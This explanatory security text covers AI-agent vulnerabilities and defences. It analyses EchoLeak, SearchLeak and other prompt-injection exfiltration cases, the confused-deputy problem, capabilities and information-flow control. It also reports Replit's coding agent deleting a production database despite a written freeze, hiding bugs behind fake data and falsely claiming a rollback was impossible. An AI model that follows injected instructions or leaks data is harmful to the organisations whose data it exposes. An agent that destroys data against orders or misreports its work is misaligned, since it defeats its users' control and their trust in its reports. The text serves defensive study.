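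A sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the developer gives the charting code a database password to fetch its own data, the code can do anything the password allows. It is safer to run the query first under a restricted database role, then put only the results in the sandbox and block its network access. The code could still draw a misleading chart, but it could not steal the password or send the sales figures elsewhere.

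### Flaws and fixes since 2025

Developers are still making the mistake that LangChain made in 2023. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components used in AI software. Five reviewers looked for flaws that an attacker could exploit only by involving a language model, and found 41. In 20 of these, the software executed code or expressions that a model had written, and in seven more it ran a model's database queries. Just over half of the 41 were rated critical, a larger share than among the conventional flaws used for comparison. The total is small partly because the reviewers excluded unclear cases, but also because most flaws in AI software do not involve a model's output.

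Newer records describe similar designs. Microsoft (2026) reported that a single prompt could start a program on a computer running an agent built with Semantic Kernel, its own toolkit. The agent had passed parameters chosen by a model into code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33324* (2026), SQLBot, which turns questions into database queries, ran SQL from a model's reply without validating it. If SQLBot was connected to PostgreSQL, a logged-in attacker could execute code as well as access data. CodeAnt AI's *Stored Prompt Injection to SQL RCE (CWE-20) in SQLBot LLM Query System* lists a second-order version in the same product, in which the malicious instruction is stored.

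Ma and colleagues also tested whether 20 combinations of AI coding tool and model could repair the flaws they had collected. The best combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws in which software executed a model's code, but none repaired more than two of the seven involving database queries. More recent models may do better.

LlamaIndex had run a model's SQL in SQLite, a small database engine whose `ATTACH` command opens additional database files. An attacker could use the command to create files on the server. One coding tool tried to fix this by rejecting queries that contained dangerous words, but its filter also blocked harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's built-in permission check, which examines the action a query is about to perform. This form of complete mediation blocks any attempt to attach a file, however the query is phrased,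 and still lets legitimate queries read the data.

Langroid, another toolkit, has had repeated trouble with model-written commands. Liu and colleagues found that it executed code without checking it, and Ma and colleagues describe a separate code-injection flaw from 2025. A third flaw followed in June 2026, in an agent that ran SQL written by a model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) classes it as SQL injection, which would place it under OWASP's improper output handling. But according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25879*, an attacker could take over the database's host machine only if the agent's database role had permission to run programs or access files. That excessive permission belongs under excessive agency.

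Langroid's developers fixed the flaw by allowing only `SELECT` statements, the SQL commands for reading data, by default. A restricted database role is still necessary, because a `SELECT` statement can call database functions, some of which do more than read. Such a role would have prevented the takeover even in the vulnerable version. MITRE advises developers to keep a generative model's output in a "non-privileged space". When an application has to run what a model writes, encoding can't make the output safe. In that case, the remedy for both OWASP categories is to limit what the output has permission to do.

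## EchoLeak: a leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an automatically loaded image

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could not send an email on its own, but its replies could contain images, which a browser loads by contacting a server. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could use such an image to steal an organisation's data. They called the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June 2025, when Microsoft listed it as CVE-2025-32711.

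An image request can carry data because a web address can contain more than a location. A page might load a map from this address, for instance:

```
https://maps.example/map.png?city=Leeds
```

The owner of the server that supplies the map can learn that someone is interested in Leeds. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026), so the owner can read the data later.

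### The boundaries that failed

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, Teams chats and internal sites, then adds the relevant material to the prompt. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how one email got past four boundaries.

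1. Microsoft used a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model. The email read as if its instructions were meant for the employee, so the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot placed the outside email in the same prompt as internal data. The model followed the email, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into an image address in its reply.
3. A filter removed outside links and images from replies, but it did not recognise every way of writing them in Markdown.
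4. The browser would load images only from a list of permitted sources. The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the data left with that request.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The email also contained an instruction for the model not to mention the email, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

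Ravia calls the misuse of internal data an "LLM scope violation" and compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with more privileges than the person who started it. The outsider had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did.

### Severity, repair and exploitation

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to the scoring details in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected systems beyond Copilot and allowed some tampering with data, while the US analysts recorded neither. Both found that an attacker needed no account and could cause a serious loss of confidentiality.

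Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public reports, that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, after some initial work that spring. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia believes no setting available to them could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and some links from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

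EchoLeak has no known victims. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft ran the service and held its logs. More than a year later, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still described EchoLeak as a controlled research demonstration.

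### Why a list of trusted domains was not enough

The list of permitted image sources was part of Copilot's Content Security Policy (CSP). A website sends this policy to the browser along with a page, and the browser enforces it. The policy can set different rules for scripts, images and other content:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://pictures.example
```

Under this policy, the page can run scripts only from its own site and load images only from its own site or `pictures.example`. If an attacker adds an image from anywhere else, the browser does not request it.

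Copilot's policy allowed images from about 30 sources, most of them Microsoft services, and blocked the researchers' first attempt to load an image from an outside server. The researchers then looked for an allowed service that would forward a request. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but Teams didn't require this.

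A CSP controls which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. Microsoft's developers had good reason to trust Teams as a source of images, since Microsoft runs it. But a service that fetches any address it receives can send data to anyone. In web security, misusing a server this way has long been called server-side request forgery.

The same weakness reappeared in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that started when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link supplied a prompt that made Copilot write private data into an image address. The browser requested the image while the reply was still arriving, before Copilot had neutralised the markup. This time the request went through Bing, a permitted domain that fetches pictures for its image search. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure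 Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, although its numerical score is only 6.5, and lists it as fixed and not exploited. Varonis advises companies to check their allowlists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users.

Some leaks bypass the browser, so a CSP cannot stop them. In 2025 researchers demonstrated Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the user's inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that OpenAI's servers made the request, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring software might have shown no sign of it.

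Mattermost, a workplace chat program, had a smaller flaw of this type in a tool that connected its AI plugin to Jira, a task-tracking system. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-31363* (2025), a record that Mattermost supplied, the software did not restrict which domains the model could make it contact, so a logged-in user could use prompt injection to extract data from a server the victim could reach.

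Mattermost's own staff found the flaw, and the company fixed it in four releases, including version 10.6.0. Mattermost rated its severity 3.0 because it judged that an attack would be complex and need the victim's involvement. The National Vulnerability Database assumed neither and rated it 6.5, according to a comparison by SUSE, a Linux company. The tool lacked a list of permitted destinations, enforced in the code that makes the request. That list can be very short for a tool that only needs to reach one company's Jira server. Copilot's was much longer because its pages loaded images from many services.

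### Where encoding and least privilege fall short

Output encoding would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack did not need a script. Copilot's reply contained an ordinary image in valid Markdown, and a sanitiser that permits images would have kept it. Encoding data for use in a web address is normally good practice, but here it would only have helped the stolen data arrive intact.

Least privilege would have helped more, but it would also have made Copilot less useful. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and an assistant that answers questions about someone's work needs much of that access. Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and add outside messages only when the user asks for them. This would have kept the attacker's email out of most prompts. But an employee may want to know whether a supplier's new delivery date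 will delay a project, and answering that requires both the supplier's email and the internal schedule.

The employee was entitled to see the data, so Copilot could properly include it in the reply. The failure came when the data went to a server outside the company, and preventing that requires a rule about where data may be sent.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a paper from Microsoft, use one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. Suppose an employee asks when a new product will launch, and the assistant retrieves the launch plan and an email from a stranger. The program assigns these labels:

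| Text | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | Public | Trusted |
| The internal launch plan | Secret | Trusted |
| The stranger's email | Public | Untrusted |
| The model's reply, including any image address | Secret | Untrusted |

The program works out the last row from the other three. Anything derived from several texts is secret if any of them is secret, and untrusted if any of them is untrusted. In the usual notation, where ⊔ means "combined with":

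(public, trusted) ⊔ (secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The model cannot influence this calculation. The program doesn't trace which words in the reply came from the launch plan, because it has no reliable way to do so.

Before the program acts on the reply, it applies two rules:

- *Secrecy rule*: secret data may go only to people and servers with permission to receive it.
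- *Trust rule*: the program may not take a consequential action, such as contacting an outside server, on the basis of untrusted text.

The employee has permission to read the launch plan, so the program can display the reply. The program cannot let the browser load an image from a stranger's server, because the image address carries the reply's "secret" label and the server has no permission to receive secrets. The secrecy rule would therefore have blocked EchoLeak's request.

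The trust rule would also have blocked the leak, but it is easier to evade. In SearchLeak, the attacker's instruction arrived as a search query, which a program could easily have labelled as the user's words. The secrecy rule would still have applied, because the private data kept its label regardless of who asked for it. The secrecy rule would also stop a leak that a model caused by mistake, without any attack.

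Even the secrecy rule depends on labelling destinations correctly. If the program treated the Teams service as an internal server, it would allow the same leak that Copilot's CSP did. A service that will contact any address must be labelled public, whoever owns it. The program must also apply the rule before passing the reply to the browser, because the browser doesn't have the labels.

Two labels are often too coarse for a real company. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list the people who may read a document. If Ana and Ben may read the launch plan, and Ben and Carla may read the budget, only Ben may read a reply based on both.

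Labels make some legitimate work impossible. Once an agent has read a secret document, everything it writes is labeled secret, so it may be unable to search the public web for the rest of the task. Costa and colleagues reduce this problem in an agent called FIDES by keeping some data out of the model's prompt until the model needs it. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks and attacks. With the rules enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o.

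These checks cover the data a request contains, but not everything an observer might infer from it. Microsoft (2025) notes that an attacker may learn one bit of information from whether an agent calls a tool at all. This leaks information much more slowly than sending a whole document.

ChatGPT has a safeguard similar to the secrecy rule. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, which is designed to detect when a request would send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the request. Rehberger, the researcher who found the DeepSeek flaw, thinks an attacker could still leak small amounts of data by using fixed addresses that each stand for one character. He also warns, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, that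 some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the safeguard or use it.

### Blocking images, proxying them or showing plain text

A developer who doesn't want to label every piece of data can change how the page displays replies.

| Measure | Effect on an EchoLeak-style request | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside images | Prevents the automatic request, but leaves clickable links | Users lose pictures from the web |
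| Fetch images through a proxy | Prevents the leak only if the proxy refuses addresses the model has composed | The developer must run the proxy and approve addresses |
| Show plain text | Prevents the page from loading images or creating links | Users also lose headings, tables and working links |

A proxy is a server that fetches an image on the browser's behalf. It hides the user's location and device from the image's owner, but if it accepts any address, it still forwards the stolen data, as the Teams service did. Reddy and Gujral recommend a proxy that accepts only addresses the application has signed. This works if the application signs addresses from its own records, but not if it signs whatever appears in the model's reply. They assessed this and other defences only in theory, without reproducing the attack or running experiments.

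For a workplace assistant, blocking outside images is usually the best choice. Most questions about emails and schedules don't need a picture from the web, and the secrecy rule would block nearly as many images because most useful answers draw on internal data. Limiting output to plain text is safer still, but it would make an assistant that often produces tables much less useful.

Blocking images does not stop leaks through links. In February 2024 a researcher found that an email could make Copilot put inbox data into a clickable link, using characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July, according to Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024). Requiring a click offers little protection if the user cannot see what the link contains. Amazon solved a similar problem in its Amazon Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

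Chat services such as Slack may also fetch a link automatically to show a preview. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, warned that this could leak data if a chatbot posted the link. An application that posts to Slack can turn previews off for its own messages.

These measures work only if they cover every route. Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. EchoLeak got past a probabilistic classifier, but also a link filter and a CSP, both deterministic. The filter missed one way of writing a link. As with Open WebUI's sanitiser, the remedy is to run the filter after the program converts the Markdown to HTML, where all images take the same form.

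### What web security already knew

Email senders have used images to gather information for decades. A marketing email may contain an invisible image with a different address for each recipient, and when the mail program loads it, the sender learns that the recipient has opened the message. Copilot's designers could have drawn on either of two defenses that mail programs use against this. Many programs block outside images until the reader asks for them, and some load them through a proxy.

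Leaks of this kind from chatbots were not new either. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral's view that prompt injection had been largely theoretical before EchoLeak is therefore too strong. Ravia claims more narrowly that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or could extract only limited data. Willison attributes such attacks to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

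Unlike the address of an ordinary tracking image, the image address in EchoLeak could contain facts the attacker had never seen, because Copilot's model wrote it after reading the employee's documents. A marketer writes a tracking image's address before sending the email, so it can contain only what the marketer already knows. Loading that image reveals little more than the time, the recipient's network address and some details of the mail program.

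Older web attacks could sometimes capture private text from a page without running a script, but the attacker got only whatever text was next to the inserted markup. With EchoLeak, the attacker could send an email asking for the most sensitive information available, and the model would find it. The attacker didn't need to know the names, locations or contents of the company's documents.

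## Hardy's compiler: the confused deputy and the idea of capabilities

EchoLeak's discoverers compared Copilot to a program that runs with more privileges than the person who started it. Programmers call what can go wrong with such a program the confused deputy problem. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer. The article tells a "nearly true story" of an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

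### The overwritten billing file

The accident involved a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form a computer can run.

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own code and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. The compiler wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
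3. To make this possible, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
4. The same directory contained BILL, the file of billing information. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

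Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm. He considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some people may be entitled to write there. Banning only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

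Least privilege would have limited the damage. If the engineers had let the compiler write only to STAT, the bills would have survived. But a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and wiped out the statistics, because the compiler needed permission to write there to do its job.

The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy says it became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler its licence, which they did for an unrelated purpose. A developer who adds a tool to an agent can create the same problem without changing the code that reads incoming messages.

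### Why the permission check passed

The compiler had the customer's permissions, because the customer had started it, and its own licence from Tymshare. It should have used the licence for the statistics and the customer's permissions for the debugging output, but its request contained only a file name, so it couldn't tell the operating system which authority it meant to use. The operating system therefore allowed the write to BILL because the compiler had permission, and nothing checked whether the customer did.

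Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Someone with a ring of keys, by contrast, has to choose one and can keep track of what each is for.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition of the confused deputy. Let *U* be the user, *D* the deputy and (*o*, *r*) the permission to perform action *r* on object *o*. A deputy is confused when *U* sends it a request, *D* performs *r* on *o* as a consequence, and:

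(*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*)  and  (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*)

In Hardy's case, *o* is BILL and *r* is writing. But the definition also fits every normal use of the compiler. Customers had no permission to write to STAT, yet the compiler wrote to that file whenever they ran it, as Tymshare intended. Miller and colleagues avoid this difficulty by referring to purpose, saying that the compiler used its authority for something other than the job that authority was given for. Purpose is much harder to put in a formula, and harder still for an operating system to check.

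Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. With it, the compiler could have tried to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the operating system would have denied access. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the remedy did not extend easily beyond files. Meanwhile, the rule for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

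The web's version of the confused deputy is cross-site request forgery. Browsers traditionally attached a bank's session cookie to every request to the bank, even if a page on another site had triggered it. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser send the bank a transfer request with a genuine cookie. The usual remedy is for the bank to put an unpredictable value in its transfer form and reject any transfer request without it. Pages on other sites can't read the value, so they can't supply it.

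### A reference that carries permission

Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT and use it to write statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name.

A customer with no capability for BILL could not hand one to the compiler. Knowing the file's name would not help, because the compiler would no longer accept names. The compiler would not need to check the customer's permissions, since customers could only hand over capabilities for files they could already use.

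Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, illustrates the difference with two ordinary Unix commands. Both of these copy a draft into a second file:

```
cp draft.txt final.txt
cat < draft.txt > final.txt
```

The shell passes `cp` two names, and `cp` opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the shell opens the two files first and passes on the open connections, so `cat` needs no other access to the user's files. In practice, Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's permissions.

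### Attenuation, delegation and revocation

Suppose Maya can read and change a sales report, and she wants a translation program to read it until Friday. In a capability system, she can first make a weaker capability that only allows reading, which is called attenuation. The program can weaken the capability further before passing it to another program, but it can't restore the permission to write.

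Passing the capability on is called delegation. Maya can do this only if she already has a capability to contact the translation program as well as one for the report. Two unconnected groups of programs stay unconnected unless someone with access to both introduces them. An administrator can therefore isolate an untrusted program by never giving it a connection to anything outside.

Miller and colleagues describe a method for revoking capabilities that David Redell published in 1974. Maya creates a small program called a forwarder, which passes requests on to the report, and gives the translation program a capability for the forwarder. She keeps a second capability that switches the forwarder off. When she uses it on Friday, the translation program's capability stops working, along with any copies the program has passed on.

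Miller points out that if the resource behind the forwarder ever replies with a direct reference to itself, the recipient can bypass the forwarder. The solution is a "membrane", which puts a new forwarder around every capability that passes through in either direction and can switch them all off together. Revocation can't undo what has already happened, and the translation program may have copied the whole report on Thursday.

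### Objections to capabilities

Most computer systems use access control lists instead. Each file has a list of the people who may use it, while in a capability system each program holds its own permissions. Critics have argued that both merely record the same table:

| | Sales report | Staff budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | Read and write | Read |
| Translation program | Read | No access |

An access control list is a column of this table, and a program's set of capabilities is a row. Miller and colleagues reply that the table is a snapshot that leaves out how programs refer to files and how permissions change. With access control lists, a program names a file one way and proves its right to use it another way, and Tymshare's customer exploited that separation. The lists also usually identify people, so every program Maya runs gets all her permissions.

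Another objection is that capabilities spread out of control, because anyone who holds one can copy it. In 1984 Boebert described a system with two security levels. A low-level program has a capability to write to low-level files and stores it where a high-level program can read it. The high-level program then uses the capability to copy secrets into a low-level file. Miller and colleagues agree that this attack works if capabilities are ordinary data. Most capability systems prevent it by storing capabilities separately from data, so that permission to read a file's data does not include permission to take capabilities from it.

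This precaution matters for agents because a language model handles only text. If a developer puts an access token in the prompt, an injected instruction may cause the model to repeat the token to a stranger. The surrounding program should keep the token and let the model refer to it by a label that is useless outside that program.

Redell's forwarder makes it possible to revoke a capability, which critics also said could not be done. Frantz (2015), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, a mailing-list post with the same title as the paper by Miller and colleagues, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that such solutions cheat by extending the capability model. The complaint is weak for revocation, because a forwarder is an ordinary program that uses ordinary capabilities, and the method was almost thirty years old when the paper appeared. The USENIX Security conference nevertheless rejected the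 paper, according to Miller (2003) in *Notice of New Thread*.

Auditing is a harder problem. A security officer may want a list of everyone who can reach the sales report, but a list of direct permissions would show Maya's forwarder and omit the translation program behind it. Miller replies that such lists mislead in any system. If Maya's program changes a file whenever Ben asks, Ben can in effect change the file, even if he isn't on its access control list. That is true, but to list everyone who can reach the report, the officer would still need to know how the programs behave as well as what permissions they hold.

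Existing software may be the greatest practical obstacle to using capabilities. Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, and that adding them to older mechanisms sometimes produced the worst of both. He reports that his company's capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones and performed very well, though he was a senior architect there and not a neutral judge. An agent's developer usually can't choose the foundation, because the agent has to work with mail servers, databases and websites that other people built around user accounts.

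### The "inherently confusable deputy"

In December 2025, David C of the UK's NCSC applied Hardy's idea to language models. He thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because security staff who know the older flaw may expect an equally complete fix. By his account, SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010, and is now rare on websites only because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

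David C suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion in a language model. They should assume that an attacker who can influence the model can use any tool it can call, and they should set limits in ordinary code. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to avoid using a language model for that job.

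Some agent failures are ordinary, repairable confused-deputy problems. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can, and it answers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC co-wrote, describes a software-update agent with permission to write almost anywhere. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. In each case the agent should have acted with the permissions of the person asking, so that the database or file system would have denied access however persuasive the request was.

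*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer chain. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. Attenuation would have prevented this if the first agent could pass on only a capability to read invoices and the finance agent had no payment authority of its own.

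That paper lists three differences between agents and Hardy's compiler. The model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, authority passes through many people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or message. The harmful input at Tymshare was also text in an ordinary field, so the third difference is smaller than it seems. But the customer who supplied that text was running the compiler, while the sender of an email may have no account on the system and may never have asked the agent for anything.

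A more fundamental difference is that in an agent, the model chooses which capability to use each time, after reading a prompt that may include a stranger's text. Capabilities would have protected the compiler because a programmer had decided in advance what each one was for. The code that wrote statistics would always have used the capability for STAT, whatever the customer supplied.

Suppose an assistant holds one capability to read Maya's inbox and another to send mail from her account. A stranger emails her an instruction to forward her latest invoice to him, and the model complies. The program uses the correct capability for each step, with no ambient authority and no doubt about which permission applies. The invoice still goes to the stranger, because capabilities don't control whose instructions the model follows.

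Narrower capabilities would help. Maya could pick her accountant from her address book, and the program could create a capability to email only that person. The stranger's address would then be plain text with no permission attached, like the name BILL in Hardy's remedy. The model could try to send the invoice there, but it would have no capability to do so.

The stranger could still cause the accountant to receive a false total or a private document. Attenuated capabilities can keep data from going to unauthorised outside destinations, but *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a destination is authorised and outsiders can observe it, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there. Such a monitor cannot distinguish an honest message to the accountant from one containing a secret, so it must allow both or block both. *DelegateGuard* therefore recommends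 combining capabilities with checks on content and rules for releasing secrets.

David C's phrase is accurate for a model, but it may be too pessimistic for a whole agent. If ordinary code controls which capabilities are available at each step, a confused model has fewer ways to cause harm. CaMeL, an agent design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this approach.

### Dropping to the other party's privileges

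David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A member of the public can't use a company's internal tools, so a model reading email from the public shouldn't be able to use them either.

The rule doesn't require anyone to detect an injection. A stranger can take complete control of the model and gain nothing, because the model can do only what the stranger could do anyway. When a prompt contains text from several people, the natural extension is to allow only what all of them may do:

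P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …

For Maya's assistant, the results might look like this:

| Text in the prompt | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Maya's question | Read her files and calendar, and send mail as her |
| Maya's question and a colleague's email | Read the files that both of them may open |
| Maya's question and a stranger's email | Read the company's public website |

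*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar intersection, but over the chain of people and programs that have delegated authority to an agent. A stranger who sends an email has delegated nothing, so they would not be in the chain. The NCSC's rule is stricter because it treats anyone who wrote part of the prompt as a possible source of instructions.

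The drawback is that the assistant loses access just when it would be most useful. It could not tell Maya whether a supplier's new delivery date would delay her project, because reading the supplier's email would remove its access to the schedule. Many agents are built to combine outside messages with inside access. The agent that handled issue reports for Cline, a coding assistant, had both and became a confused deputy.

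Developers can recover some of the lost usefulness by dividing the work. One model with no tools reads the supplier's email and returns a delivery date, and ordinary code checks that the result is only a date. A second model, which never sees the email, compares the date with the schedule. The supplier can still lie about the date but can't give the second model instructions. As with prewritten database queries, this works only for questions a developer anticipated.

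Dropping the assistant's privileges isn't enough if it reads the schedule before the email, because the schedule stays in the prompt. The program must also control where the reply can go, using the secrecy rule that would have stopped EchoLeak. It must also track who wrote each piece of text, because a colleague's email may quote a stranger's, in which case the stranger's privileges should apply. If the assistant saves notes on the email and rereads them next week, the same restriction must apply again.

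A cruder version of the rule is easier to build because the program doesn't have to determine who wrote each piece of text, but it also restricts the program when all of the text is harmless. One example is ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison (2026) welcomed. It limits outbound network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, though OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers.

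Official advice has remained cautious. Joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. That August the NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

Privilege-dropping does not restrict an agent that has read only its own user's instructions. The agent keeps all of the user's privileges, so it can still delete the wrong files if it misinterprets a request.

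## Replit's coding agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live data, although no attacker was involved and the user had told it in writing to change nothing. Replit is a service that builds and hosts software from plain-English requests. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, an online community for people starting business-software companies.

### What happened

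Lemkin posted about the project as he worked, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes many of his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, and then found the database was gone. It had contained records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

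Lemkin had declared a freeze, a period when nobody may change a live system. Replit had no setting to enforce this, so the freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, some of them in a file called replit.md. Hackaday (2025) reports that one of these was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's account connects those warnings to the freeze, while The Register reports the remark after describing 4,000 invented records.

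The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked, so Hackaday was wrong to write that everything was lost. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later said the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

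Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). He also promised a refund and an investigation, Gizmodo reported.

The evidence for why the agent deleted the database is much weaker, because most of it comes from the agent itself. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and many news reports repeated this. But a language model generates an explanation like any other text, by continuing the conversation, so the reply is not a record of what caused the deletion. An angry customer's questions also make a confession a likely continuation.

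Lemkin was able to test one of the agent's claims, the one about the rollback, and it was false. SaaStr calls this deception but also mentions a more ordinary explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

### Sorting the failure into OWASP's root causes

Programmers normally experiment on a development database and keep customers' data in a separate production database. Replit used a single database for both, and Lemkin had not realised this. All three of OWASP's root causes were present, but some mattered more than others.

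- *Excessive permissions*: the agent needed to change a development database, but with only one database, the same permission covered the live records.
- *Excessive functionality*: the agent needed its editing tools to build the app, but not during the freeze. Replit had no mode for discussing plans without those tools.
- *Excessive autonomy*: the agent ran a destructive command without waiting for anyone to confirm it.

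The agent's permissions were the most important cause of the data loss. If it had worked in a separate development database and had no password for the live one, the same command would have destroyed only test data. This remedy is much older than language models, and it works whatever the model writes.

Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Masad had announced separate databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Some older apps took longer to fix because copying an app could leave the original and the copy connected to the same database. Replit did not shut down the last of these shared databases until June 2026.

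The agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes the column from the live database too. Replit warns the user about changes that could delete data and waits for approval. The separation covers only databases that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database, what the agent can do to it would depend on the password the user has stored.

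### Why an instruction is not an access control

Lemkin's freeze was text in a prompt, so it did not provide complete mediation. The database never received the instruction and checked only the permissions of the agent's account, which allowed the deletion.

An instruction can make disobedience rare, but even a small chance of it adds up when an agent works quickly. Suppose an agent follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000 and has 200 opportunities a day to break it. If each opportunity is independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day is:

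1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Over five days it rises to about 63%. A better model would lower these figures, but an account without permission to delete could never delete anything.

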